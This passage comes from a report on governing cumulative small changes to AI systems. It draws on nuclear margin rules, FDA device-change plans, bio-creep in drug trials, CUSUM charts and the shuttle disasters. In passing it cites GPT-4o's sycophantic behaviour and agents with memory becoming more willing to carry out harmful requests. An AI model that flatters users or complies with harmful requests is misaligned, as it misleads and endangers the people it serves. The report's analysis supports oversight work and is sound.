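| Change | Largest increase allowed (rem) | Dose afterwards (rem) | Share of original margin used |
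|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 24.8 | 77.3 | 19% |
| 3 | 22.3 | 99.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 18.0 | 137.6 | 41% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 204.1 | 65% |

Each change of the largest permitted size uses a tenth of the remaining margin, so after *n* such changes the operator has used a share of 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the original margin. The dose never reaches 300 rem, but ten of these changes raise it about eightfold without prior approval.

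A second cap usually stops the series earlier. The NRC has a lower guideline value for some accidents, such as 75 rem for a fuel-handling accident. The second change in the table would exceed that value, so the operator would need approval. The table applies in full only to accidents without a lower guideline value.

In 1999 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety asked for a clearer justification of the 10 percent figure and an explanation of how margins would be maintained if the test were used often. Some members thought the guideline values gave enough protection. That is reasonable where a guideline exists, but the protection then comes from the ceiling the guideline sets rather than from the 10 percent test.

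Some commenters asked the NRC for a looser threshold of 20 percent of the gap, which would let ten changes use 89 percent of the margin. Others wanted no review until the dose reached the regulatory limit. The NRC rejected that because the rule was meant to let it check the operator's reasoning before a change took effect.

A fixed baseline would make the test much stricter. The operator could add only 27.5 rem in total before the next review, so the second maximal change would trigger one. A fixed baseline would also avoid some unnecessary reviews. Suppose an operator cuts a dose from 60 rem to 30 and later makes a change that raises it to 58. Without a fixed baseline, the second change needs approval because it adds 28 rem, just over the 27 allowed, even though the dose is still slightly lower than it was at the start. Some commenters raised a similar concern about earlier improvements.

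A limit set as a share of the remaining margin allows less change as the danger grows, which is one clear advantage over a limit set as a percentage of the current value. Suppose the chatbot's safety case sets a ceiling of 2,000 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts, and the developer must reassess when 10 percent of the margin that remained at the last assessment is gone. If the harmful-response rate rises 3 percent per update, the developer must reassess at updates 4, 7, 10 and 12. The earlier limit of 10 percent of the harmful-response rate required reassessment at updates 4, 8 and 12.

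The nuclear guidance is less strict about accident frequency. An increase of up to 10 percent in the existing frequency counts as minimal, which is the chatbot's original rule with a moving baseline. Ten such increases would multiply the frequency by about 2.6. The NRC does require each accident to stay within its frequency category, but acknowledges that these categories can be large.

NEI's guidance also lets an operator leave out an increase too small to distinguish from uncertainty. That is sensible for a single change, but every change in a long series could be that small even if their total is not, as with the cups of coffee in Luce's example. An AI developer should therefore record the estimated effect of each such change rather than zero.

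NEI (2011) kept the 10 percent dose test in draft guidance for newer plants. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend several parts of the regulations and, according to Power Magazine, includes new controls on changes.

### Combining limits on size, number and time

A limit on size works only for effects that the developer measures. A limit on the number of changes gives some protection against unmeasured effects, because the opportunities for interaction grow faster than the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. A limit on elapsed time covers unrecorded changes and changes in the outside world, such as new kinds of attack. Many countries require a thorough safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years, even if the operator has changed very little, but AI systems would need a much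 shorter interval.

As an illustration, a developer could reassess the chatbot after using 10 percent of its safety margin, making 20 changes or waiting six months, whichever comes first. In the original example, the developer would reach the 10 percent limit at the fourth update. If every update contained four changes and the measured rate stayed flat, it would reach the 20-change limit at the fifth. A developer that released almost nothing would still have to reassess after six months.

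The limit on the number of changes should count entries in the register rather than releases. Otherwise developers would have a reason to combine many changes into one large update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which makes faults harder to trace. Trivial entries such as spelling corrections would still count towards the limit, but the developer can do a short, partial reassessment when they make up most of the count.

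A "whichever comes first" rule is stricter than the aviation committee's proposal, which requires an aircraft to meet at least three of five criteria, but it can still miss a system that is just below every limit. The railway approach handles this case better because someone weighing six criteria together can judge a change significant even if it isn't extreme on any of them. However, two people may weigh the criteria differently. A developer could keep the numerical limits and also require a reassessment when a system passes 75 percent of any two of them.

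Some kinds of change should trigger a reassessment on their own. The FDA says selling a prescription device over the counter likely requires a new 510(k), because lay users may need quite different instructions. It is less concerned about moving a device from a surgical suite to a hospital recovery room, where professionals still supervise its use. Opening a staff chatbot to the public is closer to the over-the-counter case.

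The railway criteria also suggest lowering the limit for changes that the developer can't monitor or reverse. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case, because the developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. An estimate that the change is small is therefore little reassurance.

### Partial and full reassessments

When a trigger fires, the developer has to decide how much to examine. The register shows which components changed, and the links in the safety case show which claims depend on them. But the effects may extend further. NEI tells plant operators to consider indirect effects, in which a change to one component affects what another can do. The FDA gives the example of a new sterilization method that also affects a device's performance, and tells the manufacturer to review it as both a sterilization change and a performance change.

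Adding memory to an AI system obviously affects claims about privacy. It may also make the system more willing to carry out harmful requests, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' agents, so the developer should put claims about refusals in scope as well.

A partial reassessment is usually enough if the changes affect a few well-understood areas and a test of the whole system reveals nothing unexpected. A full one makes more sense after retraining, or when about half of the claims depend on outdated evidence. A surprising result in a partial reassessment should widen its scope. Under a similar FDA rule, manufacturers that decide not to file should reconsider if routine testing then produces an unexpected result.

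Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety, even if the device passes its routine tests. The FDA defines routine tests as those the manufacturer used for the original design, so they may not cover problems the change introduced. OpenAI's usual checks similarly did not cover sycophancy.

Reviewers also need to know about changes outside the area that triggered the reassessment. A new 510(k) should describe earlier changes that didn't require a filing, if the manufacturer would have documented the changed features in the original 510(k). An AI developer can inform reviewers of such changes by giving them the whole register. It should also limit consecutive partial reassessments, for instance to three, because a series of narrow reviews can leave the complete system unexamined.

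### Preventing splitting

With a fixed baseline and no expiry date, a developer gains nothing by spreading a change over time, but it can still gain by choosing what counts as one change, one area or one system.

When the NRC revised its rule, some commenters proposed criteria for evaluating several changes together. They would group changes if one made another necessary, if the operator made them to address the same issue, or if the operator had planned them as parts of a single project. The commenters wanted permission to group changes, whereas a rule against splitting would use similar criteria to require grouping.

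The FDA recommends assessing simultaneous changes both separately and in aggregate. Separate assessment matters because an improvement can offset a bad change in the combined result. If one part of an update raises the chatbot's harmful-response rate by 12 percent and another lowers it by 11 percent, the combined rate barely moves, but the developer would do better to release only the second part.

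Counting changes by area leaves the same gap as it does in aviation, so the overall difference between the current system and the last fully assessed version needs its own limit. As in aviation, a new product name shouldn't restart the count.

A supplier and its customer may also keep separate registers, each showing only a few small changes. The railway regulation makes the proposer responsible for managing risks that its suppliers introduce, and allows the proposer to require their participation by contract. A company that builds on someone else's model could similarly demand notice of every update, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get it.

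### Urgent safety fixes

Companies tend to object that counting changes will create too much paperwork. According to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes* (2017), a law firm article, manufacturers claimed that the FDA's 2011 guidance on device changes would increase 510(k) filings exponentially. Congress withdrew the guidance by law in 2012. A fixed baseline needn't be so burdensome. In the original chatbot example, it required three reassessments for twelve updates, and some of the reassessments could be partial.

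The more serious objection is that counting could delay urgent safety fixes. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, a change intended to reduce a known risk likely needs a new 510(k). The manufacturer can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it, but the riskier version may stay on sale in the meantime. A similar rule for AI could have kept GPT-4o's sycophantic behaviour in place while OpenAI prepared an assessment of the new system prompt.

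The solution is to let some changes take effect before the reassessment. The FDA does this for contraindications, which state when people should not use a device. If there is a pressing public health need, the manufacturer can add a contraindication and notify users immediately, then submit the new label under the heading "change being effected". The manufacturer usually has to wait for clearance before removing a contraindication, because removing it would allow wider use of the device.

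*FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that under the FDA's draft software guidance, updates affecting only cybersecurity would typically count as minor. Returning a device to its most recently cleared specifications would most likely not need a new filing either.

An AI developer could likewise be free to immediately restore the assessed version, switch off a tool or tighten a filter. Restoring the assessed version is usually the best option, because the developer already has evidence about it. Loosening a filter or adding a permission would have to wait if the trigger had fired.

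An urgent fix should still go into the register on the day it is released, and a partial reassessment should follow within a short fixed period, such as two weeks. Fixes can cause new problems, as Anthropic's repair did when it exposed the compiler fault.

Without a deadline, developers could label ordinary updates "urgent" to avoid the count. Someone outside the team that wants the release should confirm the urgency. If the developer misses the deadline, it should have to stop other releases that affect the same area until it has reassessed the fix. Unrelated work could continue, as it can under the FDA's guidance, which lets manufacturers immediately make minor changes that don't depend on the change that requires a filing.

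Developers can also avoid many delays because the register shows when they are approaching a limit. A developer that has used 80 percent of its allowance can schedule the reassessment before it needs to ship the next update.

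## Statistical tests for a series of small updates

The limits discussed so far treat the size of a change as known, but a developer has to estimate it from a test. Chance can make a worse version look as good as the old one. Medical statisticians have studied how such errors build up over a series of approvals, first for drugs and then for software that learns from data. Factories use an older method to detect a small, lasting shift in noisy measurements.

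### Non-inferiority margins

A new drug can be worth having even if it works no better than the existing one, because it may be cheaper or easier to take. Researchers run a non-inferiority trial to show that such a drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a fixed amount, the non-inferiority margin. They start by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and accept the drug only if the data make that assumption implausible.

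The same test works for software. Suppose an AI system answers 90 percent of test questions correctly, and its developer allows each update to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before. Ten updates can take the score from 90 to 70 percent even if every test correctly finds that the update is within the limit.

Twenty points is the most the rule permits, not a forecast. Statisticians often set the test so that an update exactly 2 points worse passes only 2.5 percent of the time. Whether a smaller loss gets through depends on the number of questions. These figures assume that the developer gives each version a fresh set:

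| Questions per version | Change in score needed to pass | Chance that an update 1 point worse passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A rise of at least 0.6 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | A fall of no more than 1.2 points | 65% |
| 100,000 | A fall of no more than 1.7 points | Almost 100% |

With 1,000 questions, an update has to score higher than its predecessor to pass. With 100,000 questions, ten updates that each lose 1 point would almost certainly all pass, for a total loss of 10 points. A larger test set makes each decision more accurate but doesn't limit the total loss across updates.

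According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, drug regulators consider one margin based on how much of the existing drug's effect the new one must keep, typically at least half, and another based on what difference is clinically acceptable, then use the narrower. Even so, if each new drug only had to keep half of its predecessor's effect, the third new drug in a chain could have an eighth of the original effect.

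China's medical regulator uses a different test for retrained software. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that retraining on new data counts as a major change if performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. The fixed baseline is good, but the rule should require evidence that performance has not dropped, rather than evidence that it has changed. In the example above, if a manufacturer tested each version on 1,000 questions, a difference would have to be about 2.6 points to be significant, so a real loss of 2 points would usually count as minor. A small test set makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, but under the Chinese rule it makes a new submission less likely.

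### Bio-creep in drug trials

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive trials in which each new treatment replaces the last as the standard, and the fourth treatment is 40 percent less effective than the original.

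Poorly run trials make this more likely. According to the same paper, if 10 percent of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. The two groups' results look more alike because some of their participants received the same treatment. An AI developer can make a similar mistake by testing a new feature mostly on prompts that never use it.

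A trial lacks assay sensitivity if it can't tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. *Through the looking glass* points out that such a trial will probably fail if researchers are trying to show that a drug is better, but if they are trying to show that it is no worse, finding no difference looks like success. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o were insensitive to sycophancy in this way.

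It is harder to say how much damage bio-creep has done in medicine, because margins that allow treatments to get worse don't prove that they have. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses drugs for preventing migraine, says the risk there "is not theoretical" because several similar drugs are already competing. It proposes tying the margin at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* adds that the comparator needs strong evidence behind it. The same should be true of the last fully assessed version of an AI system.

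Another remedy is to compare all the versions at once instead of in a chain. To find the shortest effective course of treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* compares all the lengths in a single trial, rather than testing a slightly shorter course against the standard, adopting it, and then testing a shorter one still. A developer that has kept its old versions can do much the same by running them all on the same new questions.

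### Six policies for approving updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, investigated whether bio-creep could affect software. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers update medical AI under a procedure agreed in advance, but its discussion paper didn't specify how to decide which updates to accept. Feng and colleagues simulated several possible rules.

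In this setting, a manufacturer regularly proposes new versions of a program that detects a disease. New patients provide data for testing each proposal. The two measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears. An update is acceptable if it is no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one.

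The six policies were:

- Fixed keeps the original version and rejects every update.
- Blind approves every update.
- Reset compares an update with the latest approved version, which is a moving baseline.
- Baseline compares it with the original version.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares it with every version approved so far.
- BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", does the same but gives the manufacturer more room after proven improvements.

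Reset and Baseline allow a 5 percent error rate in each test but do not limit the total over time. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of 15 time points at or below 0.2. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so slow decline counts as an error even when each step looks acceptable. BAC tests the new version against the oldest approved version first and stops as soon as it fails a comparison. Each set of tests uses part of the 0.2 allowance, which becomes available again when the tests leave the window.

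BABR divides the expected number of bad approvals by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer that makes real improvements is allowed more bad approvals. BABR also limits mistaken benchmarks in the same way. Feng and colleagues avoided dividing by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate it by switching back and forth between two versions, each an acceptable replacement for the other.

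Each simulation ran 50 times. In the first, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures switched roles with each proposal. Two such updates in a row would lower both measures by 1.25 points. In the second, proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. The third simulated a program that learned from a growing set of patients, and the fourth simulated a manufacturer that proposed only large improvements.

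The table shows sensitivity; specificity followed a similar pattern. For the first two simulations, the values are for the last approved version. For the others, they are averages over the whole run, which are lower if good updates arrive late.

| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Rise and fall, final | More data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
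| Blind | – | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Under gradual decline, Reset lost about 7 points of sensitivity, more than the 5 that any single update could lose. Its specificity also fell by about 7 points. Baseline, BAC and BABR each lost about 1 point. Blind has no figure because it always ended with a completely uninformative program.

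The rise-and-fall results show the risk of using the original version as the only baseline. Once the program had improved, Baseline let it get worse again as long as it stayed close to the original. Baseline approved 43 versions on average and ended about 5 points below Reset, which did best. BAC and BABR avoided both failures because they compared each proposal with all the approved versions, including the good ones in the middle.

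### What the protection costs

BAC and BABR are slower to accept good updates because they have to spread one allowance over many tests. In the simulation with growing data, all the policies that allowed updates eventually reached a sensitivity of about 95 percent, but at different times. Over the run, the average sensitivity of BAC and BABR was 1.5 points lower than that of Reset and almost 10 points lower than that of Blind, which approves every update. Compared with Blind, they missed about 10 more of every 100 patients with the disease.

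Feng and colleagues conclude that protection need not substantially reduce the approval of beneficial changes. That is a fair conclusion when the comparison is with Reset, but the gap with Blind is large when most updates are improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, BAC averaged 1.8 points less than Reset and 3.7 less than Blind. According to the paper's text, the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4 percent, but its results table lists a final sensitivity of 80.2 percent for both, so BABR seems mainly to have delayed the improvements.

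The window is also a compromise. If it never ended, the allowance would eventually run out and approvals would nearly stop, but a finite window lets errors accumulate over a long enough period. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. This resembles combining a full reassessment on a fixed schedule with a trigger for accumulated change.

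### Approving many updates on one test set

The simulated manufacturer continually received new patient data. Many developers don't, so they reuse a test set. Repeated testing produces mistakes even without reuse. If twelve unacceptable updates each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. Reuse adds another problem, because the developer learns from each result and may start tailoring changes to the particular questions in the test.

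Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried to do this. The developer began with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer had 100 test cases and tried 50 changes, most of which gave weight to variables unrelated to the outcome. Whenever a change passed, the developer moved that variable's weight further in the same direction.

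The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under the naive rule, which allowed each change its own 10 percent error rate, the developer had a 75 percent chance of approving at least one inferior version. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, and a change register would have recorded steady improvement, but AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

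Their remedy starts by telling the developer only whether an update passed, not its score. This limits what the developer can learn, but each pass or fail can still lead to a different next update, so twelve rounds create a tree of 4,095 possible tests. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate equally among all these tests. A total of 5 percent would leave about 0.001 percent per test, a threshold so strict that few good updates could pass.

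Feng and colleagues recover some of that lost power. When an update passes, their methods transfer its share of the permitted error to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, since chance tends to affect the results of two nearly identical models in the same way on the same questions. The strongest method requires the developer to specify in advance how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the less correction they need.

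In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds, where most updates were good, the simple correction approved 2 updates on average and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while the strongest method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order at predicting dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, though the differences were smaller. All the corrected methods kept the chance of approving any unacceptable update at about 10 percent in the first simulation.

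The approval rule in these later simulations also dealt with the weakness of Baseline. Each update had to beat the original model by a set amount, which rose by 0.01 after every approval, so later updates couldn't undo earlier gains.

### Cumulative sum charts

A test before release produces one decision per update. A developer that also tests the running system every week gets a long series of readings, and a slow decline may be visible in the series before any one reading looks alarming.

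The traditional Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from its normal value. It takes no account of earlier readings. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations. To detect a rise, the developer calculates

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

where *C*ᵢ is the running total after reading *i* and *y*ᵢ is the distance of that reading above its normal value, in standard deviations. The total starts at zero. The allowance *k* is subtracted each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero, so a run of good readings can't earn credit against later bad ones. An alarm follows when the total exceeds a limit *h*. A second total can watch for falls in the same way.

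In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that *k* should be half the shift the user wants to detect. A common choice is *k* = 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation, with *h* = 5.

Suppose the developer of the earlier chatbot tests it on only 10,000 prompts after each update. The assessed version gives 100 harmful responses on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Each update again raises the rate by 3 percent. Leaving out random variation, the chart runs like this:

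| Update | Harmful responses | *y* | *y* − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 106 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 109 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 113 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 116 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 119 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 123 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The alarm comes at the seventh update. A Shewhart chart would not raise an alarm until the ninth, when the count first passes 130. The simple 10 percent limit would raise one at the fourth, but with so few prompts, an unchanged chatbot would also exceed that limit in about 15 percent of tests.

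The chart works only if the normal value stays fixed. If the developer reset it to the newest version's rate after every update, each deviation would be only 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations. The allowance of 0.5 would cancel each one, and the total would stay at zero apart from random variation.

A statistics textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example with random variation. The first seven of 15 readings come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, after which the mean rises to about 56.5. No reading falls outside the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM chart raises an alarm at the twelfth, the fifth reading after the shift.

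The chapter also compares the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370.4 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart's upper limit is two standard deviations from the new mean. Each reading then has about a 2.28 percent chance of crossing a limit, so the chart takes about 44 readings on average (1/0.0228) to signal the shift. The CUSUM chart needs about 10 readings and also has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker for a large, sudden shift, and the chapter notes that people often use both.

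The CUSUM chart can also start with its total at half the limit, which is useful just after a repair that may not have worked. The chart then detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6.35 readings instead of 10.4, but the interval between false alarms shortens from 465 readings to 430.

A weekly test takes about nine years to produce 465 readings. But a developer that tracked 50 unrelated measures would get a false alarm roughly every nine weeks. It could raise *h*, which would slow detection, or respond to the first alarm by repeating the test with more prompts.

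### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's proposal for updating medical AI has since become the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports that Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022. The FDA's latest guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

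The plan has three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including what the law firm Knobbe Martens calls "pre-defined acceptance criteria". The third assesses their benefits and risks. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the plan should contain only a limited number of specific modifications, so a manufacturer can't use it to make any change it likes.

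The impact assessment should weigh the modifications both individually and cumulatively, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). If a manufacturer plans to retrain a scan reader on images from more hospitals and also to support a new scanner, the FDA can consider the combined effect before either change is made. Departing from the plan generally requires a new submission.

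Assessing the changes cumulatively is better than judging each one as it arrives, but the assessment is still a prediction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado showed that the order of changes can matter, so a manufacturer would need to check its prediction by testing the combined system after each change.

The acceptance criteria matter even more when a plan allows repeated retraining. If the FDA approved a plan with a criterion of "no more than 2 points worse than the current version," it would be permitting bio-creep in advance. Comparing each version with the authorized one would limit the total loss, and raising the minimum after each proven improvement would also protect gains.

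Jha writes in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) applies only to modifications that would otherwise need a new submission. Changes too small to need one fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer still has to count them separately, for instance by comparing the device with its last cleared version, as the FDA's 2017 guidance on device changes recommends.

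### What general-purpose AI lacks

These methods work best when everyone agrees on what the system is for. A program that detects strokes can have two main measures, but a chatbot needs measures of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals, sycophancy, privacy and much else, each with its own margin. Requiring an update to pass on every measure soon becomes impractical as the number of measures grows. If an update that changes nothing has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 50 independent tests, it has only an 8 percent chance of passing them all. Averaging the measures into one score avoids this problem, but then a higher coding score could offset a lower safety score.

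The tests also need labelled data, meaning cases with a known right answer, which even medicine doesn't always have. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose correct result may take up to 30 months to emerge. The test may also change what patients and doctors do in the meantime. For a chatbot, a person or another AI model usually has to decide whether an answer was harmful. If the developer replaces that grader, the measured rate of harmful answers can change even if the chatbot doesn't.

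Some outcomes are too rare to measure directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that something happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about 3 million test uses without a single case. Nobody can run that test for the catastrophes that frontier safety cases cover, so the developer has to measure warning signs such as dangerous capabilities.

The guarantees of BAC and BABR also depend on a reasonably stable population. Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which inferior updates looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of these updates, and average sensitivity was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the unchanged original. A chatbot's users, tasks and attackers change constantly, sometimes in response to the last update.

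A predetermined plan requires the manufacturer to know what it will change. A hospital can list its next three scanners, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what further training will do until after trying it.

A developer can still use these tests for narrower questions, such as how often the chatbot refuses dangerous requests from a hidden set. The developer would need to keep the same grader, or regrade the assessed version's answers whenever the grader changes.

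## How organizations come to accept growing deviations

A statistical test can show that a system has become worse, but people still have to decide what to do about it. The best-known case of people growing used to bad results is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damage in these joints since 1981, but NASA had kept flying the shuttles.

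The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called the process behind this the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA repeatedly went through the same steps:

1. A sign of danger appears, such as a scorched seal.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that it may be a risk.
3. Engineers analyse the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely.

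The acceptance then becomes a precedent. When the next shuttle comes back damaged, reviewers ask whether the damage is worse than what they have already accepted, instead of whether the design allows any damage. This can happen without anyone hiding evidence or feeling reckless. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept returning.

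### The O-ring record

Each booster was made of steel segments joined end to end. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary ring backing up the primary. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 pressure test, a joint that should have tightened instead opened by up to 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA approved larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design. By December 1982, further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened, so they stopped classifying it as a backup. NASA's rules required the system to survive a single failure, but in March 1983,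 a week before the next launch, the agency waived that requirement for the joint.

Field joints connect the booster's segments, and the nozzle joint connects the booster to its exhaust nozzle.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A primary ring in a field joint had eroded by 0.053 inches | The next flight's reviewers did not consider it |
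| 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint had eroded, the first by up to 0.05 inches | NASA accepted that more erosion might occur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring | NASA accepted the risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
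| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in two field joints | The top-level review of the next flight did not mention it |

After 41-B, NASA stopped judging the O-rings by the design standard, which allowed no gas to reach them. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. On that basis NASA cleared the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The permitted erosion had gone from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5 percent.

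A year later, reviewers were comparing new damage with damage from earlier flights. Thiokol's 18-page briefing on 51-C called the damage consistent with earlier erosion data. The one-page version for the top-level review cited the review after 41-B as a reason to accept the risk and relied on the backup ring, more than two years after NASA had officially stopped counting on it.

The damage on 51-B was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped further launches until NASA solved the problem or had good reason to believe it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Presidential Commission that the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was within "our experience base". Each damaged flight enlarged that base, so the baseline for judging new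 damage kept moving.

A limit on the depth of erosion might not have helped. A field joint failed on Challenger, and no field joint on any recovered booster had eroded more deeply than the one on STS-2. The frequency of damage was a better warning. Field joints had shown damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after NASA raised the pre-launch leak test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The test was blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings. Thiokol and NASA knew this could happen, but they wanted to be sure the joints passed the test.

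Managers also missed the effect of cold. On the night before the launch, they looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at 31°F. A change register should include the tests that found nothing wrong, because leaving them out can hide this kind of pattern.

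### Foam strikes on Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had again become used to something its design rules prohibited.

The rules did not allow any debris to come off the critical part of the tank. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-protection tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. Over the life of the program, shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents per flight. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank.

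NASA's response to foam loss gradually weakened. After the first known loss from the ramp, in 1983, NASA recorded an In-Flight Anomaly, which it had to resolve or show to be safe before the next launch. It closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, though the flight-readiness documents did not mention correcting the cause. In 1992, NASA launched a shuttle for the first time while a foam anomaly was still open. Later that year, one office called a loss from the ramp an "accepted risk", while another said it was not a safety issue. By 1993, managers described foam debris as "in-family", meaning within their experience. Under NASA's definition, even performance outside the limits could count as in-family if the program specifically approved it.

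In October 2002 a piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the ramp and damaged a booster. Managers rejected a recommendation to record the loss as an anomaly. They told the tank's engineers to find the cause by December, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. Because the loss wasn't officially an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and it does not appear in the documents from that review.

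The O-ring problem got steadily worse, but the board says foam loss stayed roughly constant over the life of the shuttle. After unusually heavy damage on one flight in 1997, NASA tested changes to the foam on nine flights. It closed the anomaly when losses from the affected panels had fallen to an "acceptable level", which was about the same as before. The reviewers needed to compare each flight with the rule. A fixed baseline set at the first flight would not have exposed the problem, because that flight had already broken the rule.

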